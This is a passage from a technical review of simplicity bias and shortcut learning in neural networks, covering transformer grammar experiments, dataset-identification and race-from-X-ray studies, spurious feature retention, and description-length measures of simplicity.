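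The researchers next mixed the two kinds of copied statement in five proportions and tracked each network's accuracy on the conflict test. Accuracy settled in some runs and kept swinging up and down in others. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 100 or 0 per cent. When 10 per cent of the copied statements had no centre-embedding, some stable runs ended with the hierarchical rule and others with the linear one, a clear case of underspecification.

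Small changes to the mixture had large effects. When just 1 per cent of the copied statements lacked centre-embedding, networks were much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Description length does not easily explain this, since the questions already contained many sentences without centre-embedding. Networks consistently learned the linear rule when only 1 per cent of the copied statements were centre-embedded. Removing that last 1 per cent moved accuracy to about 25 per cent, which is consistent with random guessing.

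The variety of sentence structures mattered too, as it had in the agreement task. With fewer than five structures among centre-embedded statements, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. Networks trained on a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to similar sentences and guessed on very different ones. With between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the linear rule.

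Qin and colleagues object that the grammar comparison explains neither why models learn the hierarchical rule late nor why results differ between seeds. On the original data, every run fell to 0 per cent on the conflict test at about the time its training error levelled off, and some runs rose later. They attribute the delay and the instability to competition between examples that favour different rules. This explains why training on mixed data gives unpredictable results, but it does not predict which rule a particular seed will produce.

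### Tests on natural text

The artificial sentences use a vocabulary of about 70 words, and language modelling has been less successful on ordinary text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by age five. They removed the sentences that directly support the hierarchical rule, then checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to correctly formed questions than to incorrect ones.

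The transformers chose correctly 54 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Simple models based on the frequencies of five-word sequences scored 57 to 61 per cent, so the transformers' small advantage over guessing is not good evidence that they had learned sentence structure. Putting the decisive sentences back at their natural rate of about 0.2 per cent made little difference. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 per cent, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent on every part of the benchmark.

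Verb agreement gave a similar result. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed Wikipedia sentences in which another noun separates the subject from its verb, along with deeply embedded clauses. They trained models on filtered text in English, German, Russian or Japanese, then on filtered English text. On their main English test, where guessing scores 50 per cent, the models scored 51 to 56 per cent. When half the sentences in the first stage supported the hierarchical rule, the score for models trained first on English rose from 56.0 to 61.5 per cent, while scores for models trained first on the other languages rose by less than two points. They froze the transformer layers during the second stage, which may have limited what the models could learn from it.

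*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also links success to variety in the training data, in this case the variety of noun phrases. In its task, phrases such as "on a mat" describe only objects during training but describe subjects in the test. Adding more sentences with the same structures but different words did not raise accuracy, which was 2.1 per cent before and 1.7 per cent after.

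## Complex spurious cues in photographs and medical images

In the experiments on grammar, mazes and collages, researchers chose the competing features. Networks trained on ordinary photographs or medical scans can also learn cues that nobody specified and that people cannot see. These cues seem complex to people, but a network's reliance on them would contradict the simplicity theory only if they were also complex for the network and it used them for a task other than detecting them.

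### Telling photo collections apart

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained classifiers to name the data set that a picture came from. The classifiers did well, which suggested that each data set was a skewed sample of the visual world. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections. YFCC holds 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC holds 12 million from across the internet, and DataComp holds a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

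ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, learned to identify which of three image collections a picture came from after training on a million pictures from each. It was right for 84.7 per cent of new pictures, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task on 100 pictures each and averaged 45.4 per cent, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

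Memorising pictures cannot explain the network's success, because the test pictures were new. Liu and He also divided one collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. Its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33 per cent, which is chance level, so a network can tell collections apart only when they really differ.

That difference could still be trivial. Websites compress and store pictures differently, which leaves traces that people rarely notice. Liu and He tried to rule this out by damaging all the training and test pictures in ways that should destroy such traces.

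| Change to every picture | Accuracy, milder version | Accuracy, stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour change | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Blur | 80.9% | 78.1% |
| Random noise | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Low resolution (64 by 64, then 32 by 32 pixels) | 78.4% | 68.4% |

They concluded that the network relied on more than low-level traces. However, a version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with a complex cue.

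On Scimeca and colleagues' scale of complexity, 7,000 parameters lies between the values for a drawn object's size (4,600) and its shape (17,600). The comparison is loose, because their networks had to fit the labels almost perfectly, while this one made many mistakes. But it suggests that much of the signal is simple for a network, even though people can hardly find it.

Accuracy may also depend on how the pictures were gathered. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy exceeded 80 per cent in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same web archive.

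### Content or traces of resizing

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what distinguishes the collections by reducing the pictures to one kind of information at a time and training a new classifier on each version. On the original pictures, the network reached 82.0 per cent accuracy with a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
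|---|---|
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Picture rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
| Short written description | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
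| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These figures can't be added together, because an outline and a description can both reveal that a picture shows a street. Average colour is about as simple as a visual feature can be, yet a classifier given only that does much better than chance, largely because YFCC's pictures are darker. The descriptions are text written by a vision-language model, so a classifier given only these has little access to traces of compression or resizing and has to use content, such as the outdoor scenes in YFCC or the products on plain backgrounds in DataComp.

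Zeng and colleagues also found that shuffling patches of 16 by 16 pixels hardly reduced accuracy. The network could therefore classify images without using the overall arrangement of a scene, much as a BagNet can on ImageNet.

The researchers made the rebuilt pictures by passing each original through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They expected this to weaken low-level traces. Accuracy fell by less than five points, so they judged that such traces probably matter less than content. However, nobody had checked that the autoencoder removed every relevant trace.

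Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, identified a trace left by resizing that the earlier tests had not isolated. The collections differ in the original sizes of their pictures, but a standard network needs every picture at the same size, usually 224 by 224 pixels. A small picture stretched to that size is smoother than a large one shrunk to it. The resized pictures therefore carry signs of their original size, and networks can learn which sizes are typical of which collection.

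In their most direct test, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures without objects and gave them to three networks trained on the photographs. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. The networks had evidently learned to use size, at least when an image had no other cues.

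They then shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size, which should make the traces more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent. Some of this drop may come from losing detail in the content itself. The size of the drop may also depend on the amount of training data, since Liu and He's network still reached 78.4 per cent on even smaller pictures after training on a hundred times as many images.

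A third test suggests, but does not prove, that the traces are sufficient by themselves. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each photograph, restored it to its original size and subtracted the result from the original. Networks trained only on these differences reached 88 to 89 per cent accuracy, higher than on the photographs themselves. However, shrinking a picture mainly removes fine detail, including the edges of objects, so the differences contain outlines as well as traces of size. Zeng and colleagues had found that networks can exceed 70 per cent accuracy using outlines alone.

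Saleknia and Sabokrou used the vision model DINOv2 to measure content without these traces. A program sorted pictures into three groups by how similarly DINOv2 represented them, without information about which collection each came from. With the best matching of groups to collections, only 46.95 per cent of the pictures were in the group matched to their own collection. The researchers concluded that the collections differ much less in content than the classifiers' accuracy suggests.

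This figure is better read as a minimum, because automatic grouping follows the largest differences among pictures, such as people against landscapes, and these may not be the differences between collections. A classifier given short descriptions of the pictures does much better, at 63.8 per cent. Saleknia and Sabokrou also compared the correctly grouped pictures with lists of typical subjects, and about 85 per cent matched the theme of their collection, such as people and interiors for CC.

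The collections therefore differ in both content and traces of size, and the network could use either. None of the three studies set these cues against each other, so it is unknown how much the network relies on each when both are present. Researchers could run a conflict test by giving DataComp's pictures the size traces typical of CC and checking which collection the network predicts. Until someone does, the high accuracy is weak evidence that networks prefer complex cues. Smoothness is a simple property of an image, so a network that prefers simple cues would use it first, although a designer who judged simplicity by eye would have missed it.

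### Diet and race in X-rays

In medical imaging, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, says in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that knees contain no medical evidence of either habit. The networks still did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

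AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a trait than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers that clinics place on their images. Suppose a study has two clinics of equal size, and 70 per cent of patients at the first drink beer, compared with 30 per cent at the second. A network that recognises only the clinic ranks a drinker above a non-drinker in 49 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and gives both the same score in another 42 per cent. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.70.

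Diet is a complicated label because it depends on a person's habits, income and surroundings, but the cue can be as simple as a marker in the corner of the image. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the possible solutions by how complex the label seems.

Removing the suspected cues helped only slightly. Hill says that when the researchers stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had ignored, and that a network could even learn the year a clinic took an X-ray. Saleknia and Sabokrou expect the same problem in photo collections. Removing one simple cue does not make the core feature the next one a network learns if several other cues remain.

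In the best-known medical case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on images from a different collection. Networks also succeeded with scans of the chest, breast, hand and neck.

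The researchers looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease may account for more of the signal than the labels alone suggest. The lower score could also reflect a smaller training set, because balancing a data set can leave fewer images.

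The experiments also failed to locate the cue in the image. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the results were better than chance. Networks still worked when filters removed all coarse structure and left an image that the radiologists could not recognise as an X-ray. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blur lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

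A cue can be simple even if it is spread across the whole image and survives so much damage. A slight difference in contrast, for example, is also present everywhere and hard to see. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study by Burns and colleagues in which a classifier recognised race from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without any information about shape or position.

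Technical settings, such as the view from which the machine takes an X-ray, also contribute a great deal to race recognition, according to Sutariya and Petersen, who attribute the finding to William Lotter's 2024 work. If staff use one view more often for some groups of patients than for others, recognising the view helps a network predict race. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses a program to describe in words how sets of X-rays differ, found large differences in reported normality between X-rays of white and Asian patients. It compares these differences to Lotter's finding that the way X-rays were taken made patients from some groups appear less abnormal than others.

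Gichoya and colleagues had argued against such an explanation because two of their collections came from hospitals that presumably imaged all patients in the same way. Their networks also recognised race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. Settings can vary within a hospital, but this result makes it unlikely that equipment alone explains the ability.

Results from heart ultrasound differ. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that ability transferred poorly. The researchers attribute the race predictions to known confounders, characteristics that happen to differ between the groups. The poor transfer fits this explanation, because a cue that fails at another hospital is more likely to come from local circumstances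 than from anatomy.

### Decodable and used

All these experiments trained a network to find the cue. They show that the cue is decodable, meaning that a classifier can extract it from the image or from another network's internal activity. A diagnostic network uses the cue only if the cue affects its diagnosis. The cue must be decodable for this to happen, but a decodable cue may have no effect on the diagnosis.

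Gichoya and colleagues write that medical networks appear to use their ability to recognise race. They did not test this themselves, but inferred it from earlier reports that diagnostic networks perform differently for different groups. Sutariya and Petersen describe one such report, in which networks missed disease more often in Black patients. They add that such differences tend to disappear when analyses account for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

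Networks use some spurious cues in medical images. A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* describes two public pneumothorax detectors that relied on this tube and performed very differently on patients with and without one. They could therefore miss untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks for COVID-19 and pneumonia that relied on which hospital an image came from.

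These cues are both simple and predictive. A tube is a distinct object that appears mainly in treated patients, and the hospital predicts the label if some hospitals see far more cases than others. Race is much less useful for diagnosis, however easily a network could extract it. Disease labels predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, so the two carry little information about each other.

To measure how much information about race a diagnostic network retains, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.64, whereas Gichoya and colleagues' networks, which were trained to predict race, had reached 0.94 or more on the same collection. The studies grouped patients differently, but the gap is large. The features learned for diagnosis predicted race much less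 well than is possible from the X-rays.

Even an AUC of 0.64 may be weak evidence about how a network diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen cite a comparison by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that a network trained on a single disease encoded race about as strongly as one trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The ImageNet network had never been trained to diagnose anything, so it cannot have acquired this information as a diagnostic shortcut. Liu and He found something similar with photo collections. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of ImageNet pictures, and the classifier told YFCC, CC and DataComp apart with 76.2 per cent accuracy.

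Sutariya and Petersen then tried to make race harder to decode by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs, blanking out everything outside the lungs, or enhancing local contrast. The table shows results on X-rays from a collection that the network was not trained on. The last column gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Difference between groups |
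|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Outside of lungs blanked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Local contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

They recommend cropping, which reduced the encoding of race with little loss of accuracy. But weaker encoding of race did not consistently come with a smaller difference between groups. Blanking out the surroundings made race hardest to decode but left the difference unchanged, while enhancing contrast reduced the difference without changing how well race could be decoded. The values in the last column vary little from row to row and have no margins of error, so the variation may be chance. If it is real, making a cue harder to decode does not reliably make a network's diagnoses more equal.

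A direct way to test whether a network uses a cue is to change only that cue, as the maze researchers did when they changed the colour of a line. An editor can erase a chest tube from an X-ray, but nobody knows how to change only the signs of race, because they are spread across the image and nobody has identified them all.

### Keeping a spurious feature after learning the core one

Synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter knows exactly where each feature is. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) gave a small network lists of entries that were each +1 or −1. The core feature was the product of one group of entries, a form of parity, and always equalled the label. The spurious feature was the product of a different group and matched the label with probability λ. Adding entries to a group made its feature more complex. Raising λ above 0.5, where the spurious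 feature was useless for predicting the label, made that feature more predictive.

The network received new examples throughout training, so it could not memorise them. It learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more predictive. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning, so interference does not require a large difference in simplicity.

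The mathematics shows how the delay depends on λ. Suppose the network has fully learned the spurious feature and nothing of the core feature. The gradient for the core feature is then

4λ(1 − λ)

times what it would be without the spurious feature. This factor is 0.96 for λ = 0.6, 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99. The core feature still grows, because the examples that the spurious feature gets wrong keep producing errors. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

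The network did not always lose the spurious feature at that point. To test whether the hidden units still carried it, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer to output the spurious feature. When λ was high, they could decode it just as well after long training, and the original last layer kept giving it weight. When λ was about 0.6, the network partly lost the spurious feature as it learned the core one.

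A small calculation explains why the weight persists. Let the core feature contribute a strength of c to the output and the spurious feature a strength of s. When the features agree, the network favours the right label by c + s, and when they conflict it does so by c − s. The average cross-entropy loss is

λ·ln(1 + e^−(c+s)) + (1 − λ)·ln(1 + e^−(c−s))

For λ = 0.9, the value of s that minimises this loss is 2.2 when c is zero. Solving for the minimum shows that this value halves to about 1.1 as c grows without limit, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe it as shrinking to zero. Keeping the spurious feature makes the network more confident on the nine in ten examples where the features agree, which outweighs its lower confidence on the tenth. For λ = 0.6, the best s is much smaller, falling from 0.4 to 0.2 as c grows.

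A network can therefore "use" a spurious feature in two senses. With c = 5 and s = 1.1, the network still favours the right label by 3.9 when the features conflict. The spurious feature affects its confidence but not its answer, so a conflict test that records only answers would not detect it. If the network has learned the core feature so weakly that c is below s, the same spurious feature determines the answer. This can happen when training data are scarce, and Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature went with worse results on limited data.

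The two features ended up in largely separate groups of hidden units, which helps explain why retraining the last layer on balanced data can correct a network's answers. The new layer gives less weight to the units that carry the spurious feature. Retraining doesn't change those units, so the feature can still be decoded from them.

Qiu and colleagues also tested features that a network can learn in steps. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length, such as

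x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Unlike with a parity, a network can learn the first term and build on it. With a staircase of seven terms as the spurious feature and one of fourteen as the core feature, the network learned parts of both at the same time.

Overlapping learning is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which rely on the network learning the shortcut first, as it did in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof. On the staircases, the examples that such methods selected as exceptions to the shortcut matched the real exceptions poorly. The number of examples in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, stayed below 0.5. Retraining with more weight on the selected examples did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group.

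Qiu and colleagues focused on spurious features that were simpler than the core feature or about as complex, so their experiments do not show networks preferring a complex spurious feature to a simpler core one. They do show that a network can retain a spurious feature, and give it some weight in its output, long after the network could classify every example without that feature. Finding a spurious feature in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that the core feature was too complex to learn.

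### Features unrelated to the label

A network can even learn features that have no connection with the label. In *Feature Contamination* (2024), Zhang and colleagues analysed how this happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For example, if pictures of cows and camels are equally bright, brightness does not help a network tell the animals apart, but the network can still learn to detect brightness.

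Once a hidden unit begins to respond to cows, each cow picture that activates it pushes its weights towards everything in that picture, including the brightness. In a linear unit, the camel pictures would push the weights away from brightness by the same amount, and the two effects would cancel. But a ReLU unit that outputs zero for a camel picture receives no update from it. The pushes from the cow pictures therefore accumulate, and the unit starts responding to brightness as well as to cows.

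This does little harm during training, because brightness is the same for both animals. If later pictures are darker, the unit responds less strongly to cows and the network can make mistakes. Brightness never predicted the label, so it is not a shortcut in the usual sense, and a designer who ranked every predictive feature by simplicity would have left it out.

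## Whether a better definition of simplicity would have predicted these results

A defender of simplicity can accept all these results and blame how simplicity was measured. Counting linear pieces, or comparing the lengths of two rules, ignores how well each feature predicts the label and which network has to learn it. Cropping changed how well texture and shape predicted the label, and changing the activation function or optimizer changed the learner. A measure that accounted for both might have ranked the features correctly every time. The comparison of whole grammars partly did this by scoring fit as well as length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for neural networks.

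### Learning as compression

Suppose two people have the same set of images, and one of them must send the other the labels using as few bits as possible. The sender can list the labels, or send a rule that predicts them and then correct its mistakes. For a model p and N training examples, the expected length of the second message is

L(p) + N·H(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. H(p) is the average number of bits per example that the receiver still needs to recover the label. According to the theory, a network ends up with the model that has the smallest total.

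Few predictors can have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2^k can be described in k bits or fewer. A short rule that fits thousands of labels is therefore unlikely to fit them by luck.

For example, take two equally common classes and a shortcut that costs 100 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time. Correcting it costs

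−0.9·log₂(0.9) − 0.1·log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per example

A perfect rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs no corrections. The shortcut's description is 900 bits shorter, but its corrections add 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule has the shorter total description after about 900 / 0.47, or 1,900, examples.

| Training examples | List of labels | Shortcut | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
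| 100 | 100 bits | 147 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 569 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 4,790 bits | 1,000 bits |

The list, which corresponds to a network that memorises its training set, is shortest with 100 examples. The shortcut is shortest with 1,000, and the perfect rule with 10,000.

The switch comes much later if the shortcut is more reliable. At 99 per cent accuracy, correcting the shortcut's errors takes only 0.08 bits per example, so the switch to the perfect rule comes after about 11,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right in training, the switch never comes, no matter how many examples there are.

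In many of the earlier experiments, including the original collages and mazes, the competing features were always right. Considering predictive power doesn't help distinguish such features, so the prediction depends entirely on L(p).

### Colours, digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) with prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns. They trained a network on a few examples and counted the bits needed to encode the next block of labels using its predictions. Then they added that block to the training set, trained a new network and repeated the process. Their estimate of L(p) is the total number of bits above the rate that the network finally reaches.

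Suppose that to learn a feature, a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 for the next 100, 0.1 for the next 200 and none after that. The total is 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 bits. For a feature that takes twice as many examples to learn at each stage, the total is 340 bits.

To measure one feature by itself, the researchers shuffled all the others so that those features no longer predicted the label. They then trained new networks on data where the features competed, and checked whether the preferred feature changed at the predicted number of examples.

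The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one test, the digit always matched the right answer, and its colour matched 75 per cent of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had many, as in the worked example.

A second test reversed the roles. The digit gave the right label 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was useless, because red stood for high digits in half of the images and for low digits in the other half. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which colour code applied, but the network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns to use it. The theory correctly predicted that networks would rely on the digit when trained on intermediate amounts of data and on the watermark when trained on large amounts. Adding more data of the same kind would therefore have made these networks less robust, which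 a plain ranking by simplicity would not have predicted.

Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They were also close in value, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. This is the most precise prediction of which feature a network will use from any measure of simplicity.

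All of these networks were small, fully connected, and trained with AdamW. Each point on a cost curve requires a new training run, which made larger tests impractical. The theory predicts a sudden switch between features because it assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of them, but the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other.

Two earlier experiments would make harder tests. In the 100-entry lists of Hermann and colleagues, networks relied more on a highly amplified feature with 85 per cent predictivity than on one with 90 per cent. If a network used only the sign of each number, the less predictive feature would need 0.14 more bits per example, or about 450 bits over the 3,200 training examples. The theory correctly predicts this preference only if amplification made the feature at least that many bits easier to learn. This is possible, but nobody has measured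 it.

In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, a linear feature was right 95 per cent of the time and the slabs were always right. Using the slabs would have saved 0.29 bits per example, or about 2,900 bits over 10,000 examples, but the networks never switched to them. The slabs may have required more bits than they saved. But measuring that requirement on the slabs alone could also give too low a number, because it leaves out the interference between features that LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof describes.

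### The choice of reference language

Marty and colleagues' costs apply only to the network that produced them. Kolmogorov complexity promises a more general measure, since it does not depend on the learner. But it does depend on the programming language. For two general-purpose languages U and V, a theorem guarantees only that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in each language, and c is the length of a program in U that interprets V. The constant c doesn't depend on x, which is why theorists often ignore it.

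*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains when this is safe. For any two fixed languages, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequences get longer. For a given sequence, however, one can make the difference arbitrarily large by choosing suitable languages.

Features such as "red" or "diagonal" have short descriptions, so the constant can easily outweigh the difference in their lengths. In the case of the maze agents, a language whose basic commands read the red, green and blue channels needs one condition for "high red" and three for "yellow" (high red, high green and low blue). A language with named colours needs one word for "yellow" and four for "high red" (red, yellow, magenta or white). Which feature is simpler therefore depends on the language, and a program that translates between the two languages is much longer than either description.

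A defender can fairly reply that some differences in program length are too large for any ordinary language to reverse. A program for parity over 20 bits is shorter than one for a random table of 1,024 entries in every programming language that people use. But almost any measure of program length would do for such extreme cases, and the reply doesn't help compare texture with shape, or one colour channel with another.

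Another description length, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also mentions, is the number of bits needed to store the whole network. At b bits per parameter, this is b times the number of parameters. We can use it to compare networks of different sizes, but it is the same whichever feature a given network learns, so it can't be used to rank the features.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory of ideal prediction supports a preference for simplicity. Solomonoff's ideal predictor combines all hypotheses that a computer could at least approximately evaluate, and people usually describe it as giving more weight to those with shorter programs. But its guarantee of success comes from giving every such hypothesis some weight, and mathematicians can define the same class of predictors without mentioning program length. Anyone arguing that networks succeed because they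 prefer simple functions therefore needs evidence from networks.

### The risk of circularity

Using the network as the reference language fixes the constant and accounts for architecture and optimizer. But it brings back the risk of circularity that came with availability, because "networks prefer simple features" then comes close to meaning "networks learn what they learn easily".

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, show what the prequential measure depends on. They take the prequential code length of the training labels and subtract the length that the fully trained network needs for the same labels. For training without randomness, and under a condition on how the network fits its data, they proved that the expected difference is at least

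E[−log₂ T(θ | X)]

Here X stands for the training inputs, θ for the final weights, and T for the probability that this training procedure produces θ when the labels vary as they naturally would. In this sense, weights have a short description if the procedure often produces them. Changing the optimizer changes T, and therefore the language used to describe the weights.

The measure still has practical value. Across 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and settings, its correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.92. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works throughout the collection would count as good generalisation. This result therefore does not show that the measure can detect shortcuts.

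Marty and colleagues answer the charge of circularity well. They measured how easily a network learns each feature alone, then used those measurements to predict which feature networks would rely on in other training runs, where the features competed. The prediction could have failed, because a network need not rely on the feature it learns more easily alone.

The answer is less helpful to a designer. Applying the theory requires a list of candidate features and a way to shuffle each one separately. Someone who has both can build a conflict test and see directly which feature a trained network uses. The theory also lets them forecast what would happen with more data or a less reliable shortcut. They can't make that forecast when nobody can isolate the feature, as with the signs of race in X-rays.

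Another way to avoid circularity is to measure simplicity with a second learner. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a small, low-capacity network to look for shortcuts. It argues that hard problems rarely have trivial solutions, so a designer should be suspicious if a very simple system solves one, even on held-out test data. The 7,000-parameter network's ability to tell photo collections apart would have been a reason for such suspicion.

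This method drops the part of the defence that accounted for the learner. The designer gets the same warning from the small network whether they later train the large one with SGD or with Muon. The small network could also miss a shortcut that is hard to learn, such as the 100 watermark patterns.

### Measures on larger networks

A fitted measure also has to work on the networks people use, and researchers have tested most measures only on small ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) tested two measures on CLIP models. One was a version of total variation, which Teney and colleagues had used for their learned activation functions.

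Chang and colleagues suspected that total variation would not distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. They instead blend the coarse structure of one image into another, do the same with the fine detail, and compare how much the model's output changes in each case. A higher ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity means a stronger simplicity bias.

They then replaced the ReLU units in two CLIP image networks with smoother ones, which should strengthen the bias, and trained the models further on CIFAR-10. A setting of 1.0 gives ordinary ReLU, and lower settings give smoother units.

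| Network and measure | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, total variation | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, frequency ratio | 1.59 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.39 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-101, total variation | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-101, frequency ratio | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

Total variation, which worked on small networks, hardly changed here and so gave almost no information. The frequency ratio rose as expected, with one exception in ResNet-101. But Chang and colleagues assumed that smoother units strengthen simplicity bias, then judged the measures by whether they agreed with that assumption, which is a form of circular reasoning.

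Extra training can also reverse which of two networks has the higher ratio. Before the extra training, Chang and colleagues' sensitivity figures for CIFAR-10 give a ratio of about 1.1 for ResNet-101 and 0.8 for ResNet-50, so the deeper network had the stronger bias towards simplicity. Afterwards, with ordinary ReLU, ResNet-50 had the higher ratio. A designer who measured the pretrained networks would therefore have wrongly predicted which one would end up more biased towards simplicity.

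The best strength of bias also depended on the task. On CIFAR-10 and two newer sets of similar images, both ResNets did best at a setting of 0.7. On photographs from wildlife cameras, they did best at 0.9. A vision transformer, which started with a stronger bias, did best on the wildlife photographs when the researchers weakened that bias slightly. None of these tests had two known features competing, so they cannot show whether the frequency ratio predicts shortcuts. CLIP models are also far smaller than the largest current systems.

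### A built-in Occam's razor

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the defence, because it used measurements on untrained networks to predict what trained ones would learn. Its main experiments used rules that assign 0 or 1 to every string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 possible rules. After a network has been trained on the right answers for 64 strings, 2^64 rules still fit its training data.

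The researchers measured a rule's complexity by how far a standard compression algorithm could shorten its list of 128 answers. They then drew 100 million sets of random weights and counted how often the network computed rules of each complexity. To predict the result of training, they multiplied these frequencies by the chance that a rule of that complexity would fit a training set of m examples, which they estimated as

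(1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of all strings on which the rule gives a wrong answer. They estimated this chance from the most accurate rules they found at each complexity. The predicted spread of complexities closely matched what networks learned in a thousand training runs with a form of SGD, for several target rules and sizes of training set.

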